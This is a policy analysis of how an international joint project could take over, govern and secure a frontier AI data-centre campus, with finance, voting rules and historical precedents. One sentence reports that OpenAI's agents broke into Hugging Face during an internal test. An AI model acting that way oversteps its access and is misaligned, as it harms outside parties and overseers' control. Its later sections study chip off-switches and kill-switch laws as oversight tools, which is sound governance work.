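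The developer of the site and the financing vehicle would lose their rent. A fair purchase price would compensate them, but a licence or a change of tenant might not. Landlords can also depend heavily on one customer. Free Malaysia Today's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure* (2025) put OpenAI's partnership with Oracle at $300 billion, when OpenAI expected annualised revenue of just over $20 billion for the year. If OpenAI lost several campuses and their income, it might be unable to pay the landlords of the others.

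The lenders would lose their claim on the chips unless the project repaid them or preserved that claim. Customers could lose their service, and they have the weakest position because they aren't parties to the sale.

### Why Belfield would work with the companies

Belfield objects to nationalising the companies mainly because it would cost trillions of dollars and meet legal and political resistance. He adds in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the US government has had little interest or experience in large state takeovers for decades. Executives also hold much of their wealth in company shares, so a plan that stopped the companies from profiting would alienate the people whose help it needed.

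The legal tools are also much better suited to getting a government chips first than to taking over a campus. The main one, the Defense Production Act, can make a company fill government orders before any others. Belfield's alternative, described earlier, is to send the newest chips to a partnership first and let companies join it to get them. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which Lockheed Martin is the lead contractor and allied governments share the costs in return for access. He acknowledges that the programme became notorious for delays and overspending.

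Chip supply gives governments power over developers, who need each new generation of chips to keep up. It gives them less power over a landlord or lender, whose money is already in the old chips and who mainly cares about being paid. A joint project that wanted an existing campus would therefore need to pay the owners for it and supply the AI company with chips in the future.

### Contractor, tenant or shareholder

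After the transfer, the AI company could run the site for a fee, rent part of its computing, or own a minority of the shares.

| Role | What the company gets | What the joint project controls | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | Its costs and a fee | The budget and what the site is used for | The company knows more than its overseers |
| Tenant with reserved capacity | A fixed amount of computing, for rent | The site and the remaining chips | The company may treat its share as private and resist inspection |
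| Minority shareholder | A share of the profits | Most of the votes | The company may push for profitable work, or invest in a rival site |

The US national laboratories are the best-known example of the contractor role. The Department of Energy has 17 of them and hires contractors to run 16. The contractor employs the staff and chooses most of the methods. The government owns the land, buildings and equipment, sets the goals and pays the allowable costs. Federal officials based at the site grade the contractor every year, and part of its fee depends on the grade. If the government replaces the contractor, the senior managers usually leave, but most of the staff keep their jobs under the new one.

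Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, shows that a government can penalize and replace the contractor running its facility. The University of California ran the laboratory alone from 1943 to 2006, when a for-profit consortium that included the university and the engineering company Bechtel took over. In 2014 a drum of waste that the laboratory had packed with the wrong absorbent burst in an underground repository and closed it for almost three years. The government cut the consortium's fee for that year to about $6 million of a possible $63 million, and later put the contract out to tender. A new consortium took over in 2018.

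The government was able to punish and replace the contractor without closing the laboratory, which is the model's main strength. But its overseers did not spot the packing mistake in time, and its investigators criticised the local federal office as well as the contractor. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, put the Department of Energy's contract management on its list of high-risk programmes in 1990. The department's nuclear weapons and clean-up contracts were still on the list in 2025.

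Researchers at Los Alamos have also used OpenAI's o3 on the laboratory's government-owned Venado supercomputer for national security work, according to Lehane. A state can therefore own the machine while a company still owns the model, and the same arrangement could work at a converted campus.

The fee would be a much bigger problem for an AI campus. The $63 million available at Los Alamos was about 3% of the laboratory's budget of roughly $2 billion. At the same rate, the fee on the example campus's running costs would be $27 million a year. Including $6.5 billion a year of replacement chips would raise the fee to only about $220 million, compared with the $15 billion the AI company could have earned in the first year. A data-centre company with no AI models of its own might accept that fee, but an AI company would want something more, most likely computing time.

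An AI company would also be competing with its own client. If it did the very large training runs in Forethought's plan, its engineers would learn things they could use in the company's own products. The national laboratories have less of this problem because their contractors have no nuclear weapons business of their own. A joint project should therefore hire one company to run the buildings and hardware and another to train models, or at least require separate teams.

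A company that became a tenant would keep its income but lose control of the site. The example company might rent half of the chips and leave the other half for the members. This is the reverse of OpenAI's reserve, in which the government rents capacity that companies own. The lease should guarantee the tenant an amount of computing and let the joint project choose the machines, because a tenant with its own halls could easily come to treat them as private property. The lease should also be short, unlike the privileged tenancy Guéron wanted for Ispra's former owner.

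Minority shareholder is the easiest role to combine with the others. The non-voting company shareholders in Forethought's plan would also have no board seats. The draft treaty admits only companies worth more than $1 trillion, which would exclude developers such as Crusoe. Shares reward a company for the project's success, but they also give it a reason to prefer profitable work to safety research. Governments should therefore keep company shareholders out of decisions about which models to train and release.

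### Contract terms for the likely failures

An operator can hide a problem or fail to notice one. Stanciuc reports that during an internal OpenAI test, the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. If a developer's systems can surprise it, a board that reads the developer's quarterly reports will know even less about them. The joint project needs its own engineers in the control room, with direct access to job records, network traffic and power data. The contract should also cut the fee heavily for a problem the contractor conceals, and only lightly for one it reports promptly.

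Employees need to be able to speak to the overseers too. According to 龙, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for improperly sharing information with outside organisations, and some colleagues privately doubted the company's commitment to safety. Staff at a converted campus would remember the dismissals, whether or not they were justified. Their contracts should name the officials they may talk to without permission and forbid the company to punish them for doing so.

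Key staff can also leave. jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* points out that researchers can move freely between AI companies because California does not have non-compete agreements. It also argues that a good team is hard to rebuild, since Meta hired top researchers from its competitors for enormous sums and still did not regain its place among the leading US companies. Strict security would make recruitment harder. Belfield expects background checks, travel limits and windowless offices to drive people away and slow research.

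A campus that mainly runs existing models depends less on star researchers than on the people who keep its power, cooling and network working, who are easier to retain. The joint project could offer all of them their old jobs at the same pay, plus a bonus for staying a year. Paying 1,000 people $200,000 each would cost $200 million, about what the example campus's servers and network lose in book value in two weeks. To train new models, the project should get the developer to lend it a named team for a fixed period and document how the systems work. It should not rely on forcing anyone to stay.

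The company could also rebuild elsewhere. A facility cap would limit the size of any new site, but it would still allow several smaller ones. A buyer could also have the company promise not to build above an agreed total for a few years. California allows non-compete promises from people who sell a business, although the sale of a single campus might not qualify. The project could avoid that question by paying part of the company's compensation in later stages, and only while the company kept to the total. Members that make chips could also refuse to supply a company that broke its promise.

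### The day of transfer at the example campus

Suppose the joint project buys the example campus to train models there and ends the AI company's lease. The company has been using 70% of the 490,000 chips for customers and the rest for research. The customers' contracts are with the company, so buying the site doesn't transfer them. If the project took the whole campus on the first day, the company would have to move 343,000 chips' worth of customer work elsewhere or stop serving some customers.

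Some customers would be affected more than others. Someone using a chatbot might notice slower replies or lower usage limits. A company that had built its software on the model could see its product fail. A customer that rented tens of thousands of chips directly would have the most trouble, because few other sites could host it at short notice.

The joint project should therefore take the research chips first and let the company keep serving its customers for six months, on fewer chips in the second half:

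| Time | Customers | Staff | Trade secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months before transfer | The company tells them the dates and starts moving the largest | The project offers every site employee a job | Both sides list where weights, code and customer data are stored |
| Transfer day | Service continues on 343,000 chips | Site staff start work for the project; company specialists stay on loan | The company erases the servers on the research side while inspectors watch |
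| Three months after | Service continues on about 170,000 chips | The project's engineers take over more of the specialists' work | The company erases the next group of servers |
| Six months after | Those who remain have moved, or the company rents capacity at market price | Most specialists leave; bonuses follow at one year | The company removes its last weights and encryption keys |

If the project charged the company only its share of the rent and running costs, the company would keep about $4 billion over the six months. The two sides could count that towards the company's compensation for losing the lease, so the project would need less cash. The members would get 147,000 chips on the first day, enough to start research and test their own systems before the larger training runs.

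The purchase contract should state that buying a server doesn't include a right to the data on it. During the six months, the weights would stay encrypted with the company's keys, and the company would remain responsible for its customers' conversations and files. The joint project's staff could run the power, cooling and network without seeing the weights or the customers' data. The staff would also have to control the system that assigns jobs to chips, since otherwise the company could use the chips set aside for its customers for its own training run.

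The company might still threaten to withdraw its models on the first day to get a better price. To guard against this, an independent agent could hold an encrypted copy of the current model and release it to the project only if the company stopped the service without good reason. The licence would allow the project to run that model for existing customers until the six months were over, but not to train it further or copy it elsewhere. The company would probably resist even this, because its weights would be outside its control for the first time. Instead, the company could keep enough spare capacity at its other sites to serve the most important customers if the service stopped, which would protect them without anyone else holding the weights.

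## Voting, access to computing time and protection of secrets

Once a joint project has a campus and an operator, its members still have to agree on who decides what the site does, how much computing time each member gets, and who may see the technology. A member could have a small vote but a large share of the computing time, or pay a quarter of the cost and never learn how the machines work. Governments have already tried several such arrangements with satellites, supercomputers and uranium enrichment.

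### Votes at Intelsat

MacAskill modelled his "Intelsat for AGI" on Intelsat, whose members had very unequal votes. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the US, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964 under interim agreements. Each member's share of the votes matched the share of capital it paid in. Both depended on its expected use of the satellites, which the founders estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted long-distance domestic calls, so American traffic with Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico raised the US share, and the US started with 60.1% of the votes.

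As more countries joined, the founders' shares fell in proportion. New members could never hold more than 17% between them, which kept the US at 50.5% or above. (Taking 17% off 60.1% leaves 49.9%, so one of these figures must be slightly off.)

Under a simple majority rule, the US could have outvoted all the other members combined. Fourteen kinds of important decision therefore required the US to win a further 12.5% of the votes from other members. For some of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% if the members still disagreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5%, so with their support the US could then overrule every European government. It seldom had to, because the members made most decisions unanimously.

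The European governments accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. Everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, which would strengthen Europe's position in the next negotiation. Talks on a permanent agreement began in 1969, and the agreement took effect in 1973. It capped the US share of the votes at 40%, however much the US used the system, and gave every country one vote in a new assembly. Intelsat also took over management from COMSAT, the American company that had run the satellites, after a transition that lasted until 1979.

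With Intelsat, the US traded long-term influence for a fast start and control over early choices, such as the type of satellite. Forethought points out that it may be less willing to make that trade for AI if it expects its lead to grow. The timing is also worse for the partners, because the draft treaty for Intelsat for AGI is also interim, and its permanent terms could come as late as five years after the project develops AGI. If the US had pulled far ahead by then, its partners would have much less to bargain with than the Europeans had in 1969, so they should treat the interim votes as more important than the permanent ones.

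### MacAskill's voting rule

In Forethought's plan, votes depend on equity, meaning each member's share of the investment. The US would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% together, or just under 2% each on average. The plan reserves 10% for countries in good standing, which requires not training very large models without permission. It would divide half of that equally among them and half by population. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries, companies and individuals, but only countries could vote.

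Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the US would have by itself. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of nine). These decisions include choosing the company that develops the AI, setting limits on the values it trains into the models, deploying a model, releasing its weights and amending the treaty.

If all shares are voted, the US and the other founders together have 67% of the vote, just above the 66.7% threshold. If all the other shareholders opposed a decision, the founders would have to be almost unanimous to pass it, because one founder with an average share could defeat it. With outside support, the US would need fewer founders' votes, but at least five founders would still have to agree. Nothing could pass without the US, because everyone else combined has only 48%. The shareholders outside the founding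 group have 33%, slightly less than they need to block a major decision on their own.

The result changes if some shares don't vote. Unsold shares have no owner to vote them, and companies have no voting rights. If "two thirds" means two thirds of the shares that can vote, the US share of the vote rises as the total falls:

| Which shares vote | Total voting (% of equity) | US share of the vote | What the US needs from others to reach two thirds |
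|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 points of equity |
| All except half of the 23% for sale | 88.5 | 58.8% | 7.0 points |
| All except the 23% for sale | 77 | 67.5% | Nothing |
| Only the founders' | 67 | 77.6% | Nothing |

The US alone has at least two thirds of the votes whenever 78% or less of the equity can vote (52 ÷ 78 is exactly two thirds). It would therefore pass the vote test alone until other countries had bought more than one percentage point of the shares for sale. The project would probably begin this way, because it would sell those shares in stages. The last row is also possible, because the plan does not make clear whether the 10% reserved for countries in good standing would carry votes. Countries outside the project would receive some of its profits, but the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership.

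In those cases the founders' test would be the only check on the US. Any four of the other founders could block a major decision, even if they held about 7.5% of the equity between them. But the test appears only in the main proposal. The draft treaty in the appendix requires only two thirds of the vote, so the US could amend the treaty on its own while the 23% remained unsold. The omission is probably an oversight, but negotiators who copied the appendix would repeat it.

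The treaty could instead set its threshold at two thirds of all equity, sold or not. Until the remaining shares were sold, the US would then need support from nearly every other founder, which would protect the partners but could easily paralyse the project. Intelsat's rule seems better, because it required a fixed percentage from members other than the US. If Intelsat for AGI also required 12.5 percentage points from other members, the US would at first need support from founders holding five sixths of the non-US founders' equity. That support would become easier to find as more countries bought in, but the US could never pass a decision alone.

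A project that owned a converted campus would also need a longer list of major decisions. The present list doesn't include dividing the computing time or enlarging a site, so the US could decide both by simple majority. Enforcement is on the list, so the US can veto any action against itself. If a member could not vote on its own breach, action against the US would need 32 of the remaining 48 points. The other founders would need to get 17 of those from the rest of the shareholders.

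### Votes and ownership at EuroHPC

The EU is the largest member of EuroHPC, its joint undertaking for supercomputers, and can block the board's decisions but can't take them alone. EuroHPC's 2021 regulation gives the EU half of the votes and the participating countries the other half. When the board buys a particular machine or transfers its ownership, the countries vote in proportion to what they have contributed to that machine, and a decision needs 75% of all votes. The EU therefore needs the support of countries with at least half of the national votes. Since the countries always have the full 50% between them, no member gains votes from unsold shares.

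EuroHPC owns its largest supercomputers outright, and the EU pays up to half of their purchase and running costs. EuroHPC owns the mid-range ones jointly with the host country, or with a group of countries that share the hosting, and the EU pays up to 35%. In both cases the hosts pay the rest.

A hosting entity, usually a national supercomputing centre, provides the building and runs the machine. It signs a hosting agreement before EuroHPC starts to buy anything. The agreement sets the quality of service, liability for problems, the method of counting each user's time and the terms on which ownership may later change. Every January the hosting entity must send the board an audit report and data on how users spent the EU's time. A joint project should likewise get the operator's duties in writing before it pays for a campus, while it can still withdraw.

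The EU's share of computing time is proportional to its share of the cost, up to 50% on the largest machines and 35% on the mid-range ones. The host country gets the rest. Public bodies use the EU's share free of charge after a review of their projects. Companies pay market prices for commercial use, which may take up no more than a fifth of the EU's time.

Two provisions on military use would cause trouble at an AI campus with rival states as members. The EU can demand direct access to the machines in emergencies and in cases it considers essential to its security and defence. The 2021 regulation also included wording that use should focus on civilian applications, but an amendment in January 2026 removed it. At a site meant to build trust between the US and China, both countries would want a rule closer to CERN's ban on military work.

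Five years after one of EuroHPC's largest supercomputers passes its acceptance test, the board may transfer it to the hosting entity, sell it or scrap it. A hosting entity that takes the machine pays its remaining value. The board must transfer mid-range machines to their hosts once they have fully depreciated. Such a transfer is sensible when the host is a trusted laboratory and the machine is nearly obsolete. At a campus above a facility cap, the board should have to remove enough chips to meet the cap before a transfer.

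### AI gigafactories

The amendment, which took effect on 20 January (EuroHPC JU, 2026), also created a different arrangement for the EU's much larger AI gigafactories. Under *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the European Union, 2026), the EU pays up to 17% of the capital cost of a gigafactory's computing equipment, and one or more countries must at least match its contribution. A consortium, which may include private companies and chip suppliers, pays the rest and all the running costs.

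EuroHPC owns the EU-funded part of the equipment for at least five years. The EU can instead spend the same money on guaranteed computing time, without owning any of the equipment. If ownership later passes to the consortium, the consortium compensates the EU for the equipment's remaining value with extra computing time, whereas a hosting entity would pay cash.

The consortium manages the site, but a public body made up of the Commission and the countries that helped to pay must approve certain steps in advance. These include access deals with foreign organisations that raise security concerns, a change of ownership, moving critical assets out of the EU and a significant change in the site's strategic purpose. Large training runs are not on the list, so if the consortium used its own share of the chips to train a model that alarmed the governments, the governments would have to argue that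 the run had changed the site's purpose. To control what a campus trains, a joint project would need the right to approve individual runs.

EuroHPC's existing AI factories, which are smaller sites for mid-sized models, may grow into gigafactories, and the public money already in them counts towards the public share. This is one of the few legal routes anywhere for changing the ownership of an AI site while it keeps operating. But because the consortium pays for the expansion, a largely public site would usually become largely private, which is the opposite direction from conversion.

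Bidding for the sites has only just begun, with Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) reporting the call's launch on 30 July. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) put the total sought at €30 billion, of which only about €1 billion was committed. If public contributions stayed at that level and the whole sum was spent on computing equipment, public users would get about 3% of the computing time.

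### A year of computing at the example campus

If the example campus's 490,000 chips all ran for the full 8,760 hours in a year, they would provide about 4.3 billion chip-hours. Maintenance would reduce that somewhat, but everyone's share would shrink in proportion. With the joint project in the EU's place, EuroHPC's rules would divide the time like this:

| Rule | Joint project | Host state or other contributing states | Private consortium |
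|---|---|---|---|
| Largest supercomputers, at the 50% limit | 2.15 billion chip-hours | 2.15 billion | None |
| Mid-range supercomputers, at the 35% limit | 1.50 billion | 2.79 billion | None |
| AI gigafactories, with 17% each from the project and the states | 0.73 billion | 0.73 billion | 2.83 billion |

Under the rule for the largest machines, the project would pay $13 billion for half of the servers and network, plus about $450 million a year in running costs. It could rent out up to a fifth of its half, or a tenth of the whole campus. At the first-year rents assumed earlier, that would bring in $2.4 billion. After running costs, the remainder would cover about 60% of the project's share of replacement chips. The members would have to pay for the rest, and their contribution would grow as rents fell.

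The gigafactory rule would be cheaper for governments. The project would pay $4.4 billion for 17% of the equipment and receive computing time worth about $4.1 billion in the first year alone. These terms are generous because the consortium also pays for the land, buildings and power without getting any extra time in return. If time depended on the full $38 billion cost of the campus, the same $4.4 billion would buy less than 12% of the time. A company already earning $24 billion a year from its campus would be unlikely to accept the rule unless it needed public money, a permit or chips it couldn't otherwise get.

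Members would also have to decide how each of them can use its percentage of computing time. A member with 17% could use 83,000 chips all year or the whole campus for 62 days. A steady supply of chips is more useful for serving customers or running many small experiments. A member doing a large training run would want as many chips as possible at once, and everyone else would have to stop work while it used them.

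This matters even more to small members. If the founders in MacAskill's proposal divided the time by equity, those other than the US would get an average of about 9,200 chips each for the year, equivalent to the whole campus for seven days. A run of 10^27 FLOP takes about ten days on the whole campus, so a typical founder could not complete one with a single year's allocation. It would have to save time from one year to the next or pool it with another member. The agreement should allow both, provided the project approves the run.

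The treaty should set the division of computing time by formula and require a large majority to change it. If the board could reallocate time by simple majority, the US could outvote its partners under MacAskill's rule and take the computing time they had paid for. EuroHPC's members don't face that risk, because the regulation ties each machine's hours to the contributions.

### Urenco and Eurodif

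A member that has votes and computing time may still know little about the technology. Intelsat gave its members free access to inventions and technical data, and European governments joined partly to get them. It could be this open because most of what it ran was commercial. Even so, American arms export rules made it hard for Intelsat to obtain information from military satellite systems. At an AI campus, the valuable knowledge would include model weights, training methods and security weaknesses, all of which have military uses.

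European countries faced a similar problem with uranium enrichment in the early 1970s and solved it in two ways. The IAEA's expert group compared the results in its 2005 report:

| | Urenco | Eurodif |
|---|---|---|
| Original members | UK, West Germany, Netherlands | France, Italy, Spain, Belgium, Iran |
| Plants | One in each country | One, in France |
| Who knows the technology | All three members | France |
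| What the partners get | Access to the technology, a role in management and income from sales | Enriched uranium in proportion to their investment |
| Who handles security | A committee of the three governments | France |
| Main difficulty | Disagreements over technology and investment | Partners that could not use their share |

Urenco separates political decisions from commercial ones. Under the Treaty of Almelo, in force since 1971, a Joint Committee of the three governments decides on safeguards, secrecy, the transfer of technology to outsiders, the sites of major plants and which customers are suitable. The company runs the plants and decides whether a project makes commercial sense. The IAEA group reported that this division had never disrupted the company's operations.

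Urenco's owners agreed much less easily about money. They originally meant to develop one type of centrifuge together, but each had already spent heavily on its own design, and in 1974 they let each continue separately. They had also planned to own every plant in equal parts. When they disagreed over when to build new plants and how to sell the output, they changed this to two thirds for the host country's shareholder and one third for the partners. Later they raised the national share to 90%. In the late 1970s and the 1980s, Urenco was in effect three national companies working in partnership.

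The members eventually brought all the plants back under a single owner with multinational management. A reorganisation in 1993 put the headquarters and plant design in the UK, centrifuge manufacturing in the Netherlands, and research and development in Germany. The Joint Committee kept its role throughout these changes because its powers came from the treaty, not from shareholdings. Keeping the two separate would also help at an AI campus, because members that disagreed about paying for the next set of chips could change their stakes without renegotiating the rules on secrets.

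The division of labour also makes it harder to leave. After the treaty's first ten years, any member could withdraw on one year's notice, and a new national company could then take over the plant on its territory. The existing machines would keep running, but the country would struggle to make centrifuges for new plants or rebuild its research, because its former partners would have much of the expertise. An AI project could copy this by placing chip maintenance, software and security testing in different countries. This arrangement would take effect more slowly than a cut-off, since a host that withdrew could keep using its existing chips for several years. A withdrawal clause should therefore require the host to bring the campus below the facility cap before the notice period ends.

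Eurodif was simpler, because France ran the plant and did not share the technology of the barriers that separate the uranium isotopes. The IAEA group thought this made Eurodif a better model than Urenco for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

Eurodif's partners took a commercial risk. Italy had signed up for 23% of the output, but its nuclear power programme grew more slowly than planned. It had to accept and pay for uranium it could not use, so it sought to change its terms. Iran had the same problem and got back most of its original investment. As these two countries cut back, France's share rose sharply, and Eurodif became less multinational.

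A government that bought a fixed share of an AI campus could end up in Italy's position if its researchers and companies were slow to use it. It would be worse off in one way, because unused computing time can't be stored for years as enriched uranium can. The agreement should let members sell or lend time to one another, and let the project sell whatever is left. It should not let the host take over unused shares permanently, because control could then gradually return to one country without anyone breaking the treaty.

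Eurodif's partners were also poorly placed to judge large technical decisions. When the plant's method became outdated and France planned to switch to centrifuges, the partners could vote on the change in general terms, but they could not see France's confidential, detailed assessment of the risks and had to trust it. Partners in an AI project would face a similar choice every few years, when the host proposed spending $26 billion on new chips. A small panel of experts trusted by both the host and the partners could read the host's secret assessment and tell the partners only whether the panel agreed with it.

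### Members with and without advanced AI

The IAEA group concluded that Urenco's model suits partners that have already developed their own know-how, and that Eurodif's is better when most of them have not. This reasoning applies well to AI. A country with its own frontier developers learns less from a shared campus, and it has a reason to keep the rules because it also has secrets to protect. One stolen set of weights could give a country without such developers years of progress.

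Urenco's history suggests some caution about protecting secrets, even when the partners are equals. In the mid-1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer at a subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons programme. A committee of governments can decide who may receive technology, but enforcing that decision depends on security at every supplier, and an AI campus also has many suppliers.

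The IAEA group distinguished four levels of access to enrichment technology, which have rough equivalents at an AI campus:

| Level of access | What it could mean at an AI campus | Members it suits |
|---|---|---|
| None | Use of finished models, or computing time over a network | Countries without frontier developers |
| How to operate the plant | Running power, cooling and job schedules, with models encrypted | Countries that want to help watch the site |
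| How to assemble and maintain it | Replacing servers and changing the network between chips | Countries with experience of large computing centres |
| Full access | Model weights, training code and research results | Countries that already train frontier models |

Most governments would belong in the first two rows. They could buy computing time as Eurodif's partners bought uranium, and send engineers to help run the site without giving them access to the models. This would protect secrets but leave these governments dependent on the host for all their computing time. The project could reasonably let them keep copies of its less dangerous models, but probably not of the most capable ones.

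Forethought's history of Intelsat suggests giving founding members full access to the technology and later members less. With MacAskill's founding members, this would give New Zealand full access even though it has no frontier developer, while China, which has several, would get less if it bought in later. The IAEA group's reasoning instead suggests basing access on what each country can already do. New Zealand could then keep its founder's vote on whether to release a model, even if its engineers never handled the weights.

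The US and China are the clearest case for Urenco's model. Neither would want to show the other its best work at the start, so they could begin as Urenco operated after 1974, with each member using its own technology under common political rules. At the example campus, each country could run its own models in separate buildings and keep its weights to itself. A joint committee would approve large training runs, choose which outside customers could use the site and decide what technical information could leave it. Other members could buy computing time without joining that committee, much as Eurodif's partners bought uranium. If the arrangement lasted, the US and China could later develop a shared model for a limited purpose, such as defending power grids against cyberattacks, while keeping their most capable systems separate.

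## Preventing any one state from taking the site, and testing that control has moved

Members keep their votes, computing hours and access only as long as the host state respects them. The host controls the territory, the police and the power lines. If its government decides to take the campus, a treaty gives the other members a legal claim but doesn't keep soldiers out of the building. MacAskill's plan, in a note for Forethought, includes off-switches and encrypted model weights in case the US takes full control of the data centres after the project creates AGI.

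Technical safeguards can't keep the host out either. At best, they make a seizure obvious within hours and leave the host with chips it can't run or a model it can't open.

### Safeguards in use and safeguards on paper

Staffing the site with people from several states is the safeguard that would be ready first. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI chips from deployable to speculative, and rates on-site inspection as deployable. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests having one person from each major bloc of states in chip factories at all times. The same rule would suit a campus control room. Filling one post around the clock takes about five people, so eight foreign members with one post each would need about 40. At $200,000 per person, these staff would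 cost about $8 million a year, less than 1% of the example campus's running costs.

Foreign engineers can warn the other partners of a takeover, but the host can expel them. The partners would then need a way to limit the machines from abroad. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives the most detailed published design. Its chips would stop unless they kept receiving permission to run, because the partners might be unable to send a command to a site they had lost.

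Each chip would contain thousands of tiny circuits, each controlling a part the chip needs to work. A circuit generates a random number and sends it to whoever holds the secret key. The keyholder signs the number and returns it as a licence, which adds to the circuit's allowance. Computing uses up the allowance, and when it runs out, the circuit shuts off the part it controls. Petrie estimates that 10,000 such circuits would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100.

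Petrie suggests making licences valid for days, so that a broken cable doesn't stop the site. But a host that seized the campus could use whatever time was left. With a three-day licence, the example campus could complete about 30% of a 10^27 FLOP run before its chips stopped. A chip's allowance also returns to zero whenever it loses power, so the campus could not restart after a blackout without the key holders.

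Petrie mainly wants to stop a well-funded private group from secretly unlocking chips, and treats a state with physical access as a harder case. A host that has taken a campus is such a state, so members should expect an off-switch only to delay it. Ansari thinks designers should aim for hardware that reveals tampering, as in IAEA verification, rather than for complete protection.

No chip maker has built Petrie's circuits into an AI chip. Ansari cites an estimate that controls of this kind would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. The first chips at a converted campus would wear out before then. Petrie had earlier proposed a version that would run in firmware, the software built into a chip, and use existing security hardware. It would be quicker to introduce but less robust.

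Ansari describes a milder design that slows a GPU to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. At that speed, a ten-day training run would take almost three years. Ansari notes that the scheme resembles an Intel product that unlocks chip features for a fee.

Chip makers already offer location tracking. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and estimates their locations partly from communication delays. On 30 November Nvidia began requiring newer cloud companies outside the US to use such software, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*. Nvidia says the service has no kill switch, as Mujtaba reported in *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking*. The software could show that chips had left a converted campus, but it couldn't shut down those still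 there.

The industry's public doubts about such controls deserve some scepticism. The US Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking rules in a proposed Chip Security Act "potentially infeasible". But the bill's co-sponsor, Bill Foster, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review report. Tracking chips is, however, much easier than building a switch that works against a government.

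American lawmakers also proposed a bill in July that would let homeland security officials order a company to shut down a model that had taken risky actions its developer did not intend (Rozen, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, 2026). Developers would have to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Because only the US government could give the order, the bill would not protect foreign partners against a seizure, but a joint project might be able to reuse the engineering.

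Multi-party approval is further off. Ansari rates it speculative and reports that no prototype exists. Designers still have to settle who keeps the keys, who chooses the signatories and what happens when a signatory doesn't respond. A project could use a cruder version now by having engineers from several governments approve large jobs through the software that assigns work to chips. This would constrain the operator in ordinary times, but not a host state that had already taken the site.

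Rival states would also have to trust the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes using chips in place of a neutral inspector, because an inspector that every major power would trust is extremely difficult to find. But chips designed by one side would raise the same problem. Aarne and Petrie would therefore give each chip two security processors, one from each bloc, and lock the chip if their outputs differ. In their illustration, this raises the added cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. On the example campus's $26 billion of servers and network, the extra 5% would be at most $1.3 billion. The US and China would probably rather pay that than accept a switch designed by the other.

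Dividing the weights protects the model rather than the chips. MacAskill proposes encrypting them, giving each founding member a part, and requiring two thirds of the founders (six of nine) to agree before anyone could decrypt them, "if technically feasible". This works best while the model is stored, because the chips need usable weights to run it. The Future of Life Institute's *Hardware-Backed Compute Governance* describes a proof of concept for running a valuable model on hardware that belongs to an untrusted party. Extending that to a frontier model and nine governments would be a large step.

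The project could also put its sites in several states, as the Acheson–Lilienthal report recommended for nuclear plants. If one host seized its site, the partners would still have some computing capacity elsewhere, but the host could complete a 10^27 FLOP run in ten days on a campus like the one in the example.

| Safeguard | Readiness | Effect if the host takes the site |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed staff and inspectors | Usable now | Other members learn of it quickly |
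| Location tracking | In commercial use | Shows whether chips have moved |
| Off-switch in firmware | Proposed for existing security hardware | May stop or slow the chips |
| Off-switch built into chips | Paper design, years from wide use | Chips stop when their licences run out |
| Multi-party approval in hardware | No prototype | The host can't start new work alone |
| Divided weights | Proposed; running encrypted models has a proof of concept | Stored models stay closed |
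| Sites in several states | No new technology needed | Partners keep some computing capacity |

### How many members should be able to stop the site

MacAskill would give the leaders of all nine founding members access to the off-switches. The natural reading is that any one leader could act alone, though he doesn't specify this. The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy suggests a threshold of around 30% of members, or three of the nine, but is open to requiring more than half. The lower threshold is meant to prevent a group of states from shielding a dangerous project, while also preventing one or two states from abusing the switch.

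Both plans make it easy to stop work. MacAskill's plan also makes it hard to open the weights, since any four founders can refuse. A disagreement therefore leaves the chips off and the model closed. This is the safer result if members fear a seizure, but it is expensive if their fear is mistaken.

Suppose nine members each hold a switch, and each has an independent 2% chance a year of using it wrongly, through a mistake, a hacked system or a political quarrel. If any one of them can stop the campus, the yearly chance of a wrongful stop is 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%. If three must agree, the chance falls to about 0.06%. At the rents assumed earlier, each day the campus is stopped would cost about $66 million in lost income.

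A higher threshold also makes it harder to stop a real seizure. The table assumes that the host is one of the nine and won't act against itself, and that each of the other eight has an even chance of acting in time. With Petrie's licences, members stop the chips by refusing to sign, so the second column shows how many must keep signing.

| Members needed to stop the campus | Signatures needed to keep it running | Yearly chance of a wrongful stop | Chance of stopping a seizure |
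|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 17% | 99.6% |
| 2 | 8 | 1.3% | 96% |
| 3 | 7 | 0.06% | 86% |
| 6 | 4 | About 1 in 200 million | 14% |
| 9 | 1 | Practically zero | None |

On these numbers, a threshold of two or three members for stopping the chips looks best. A threshold of six, which MacAskill requires for opening the weights, would protect the host's income far better than it would protect the partners.

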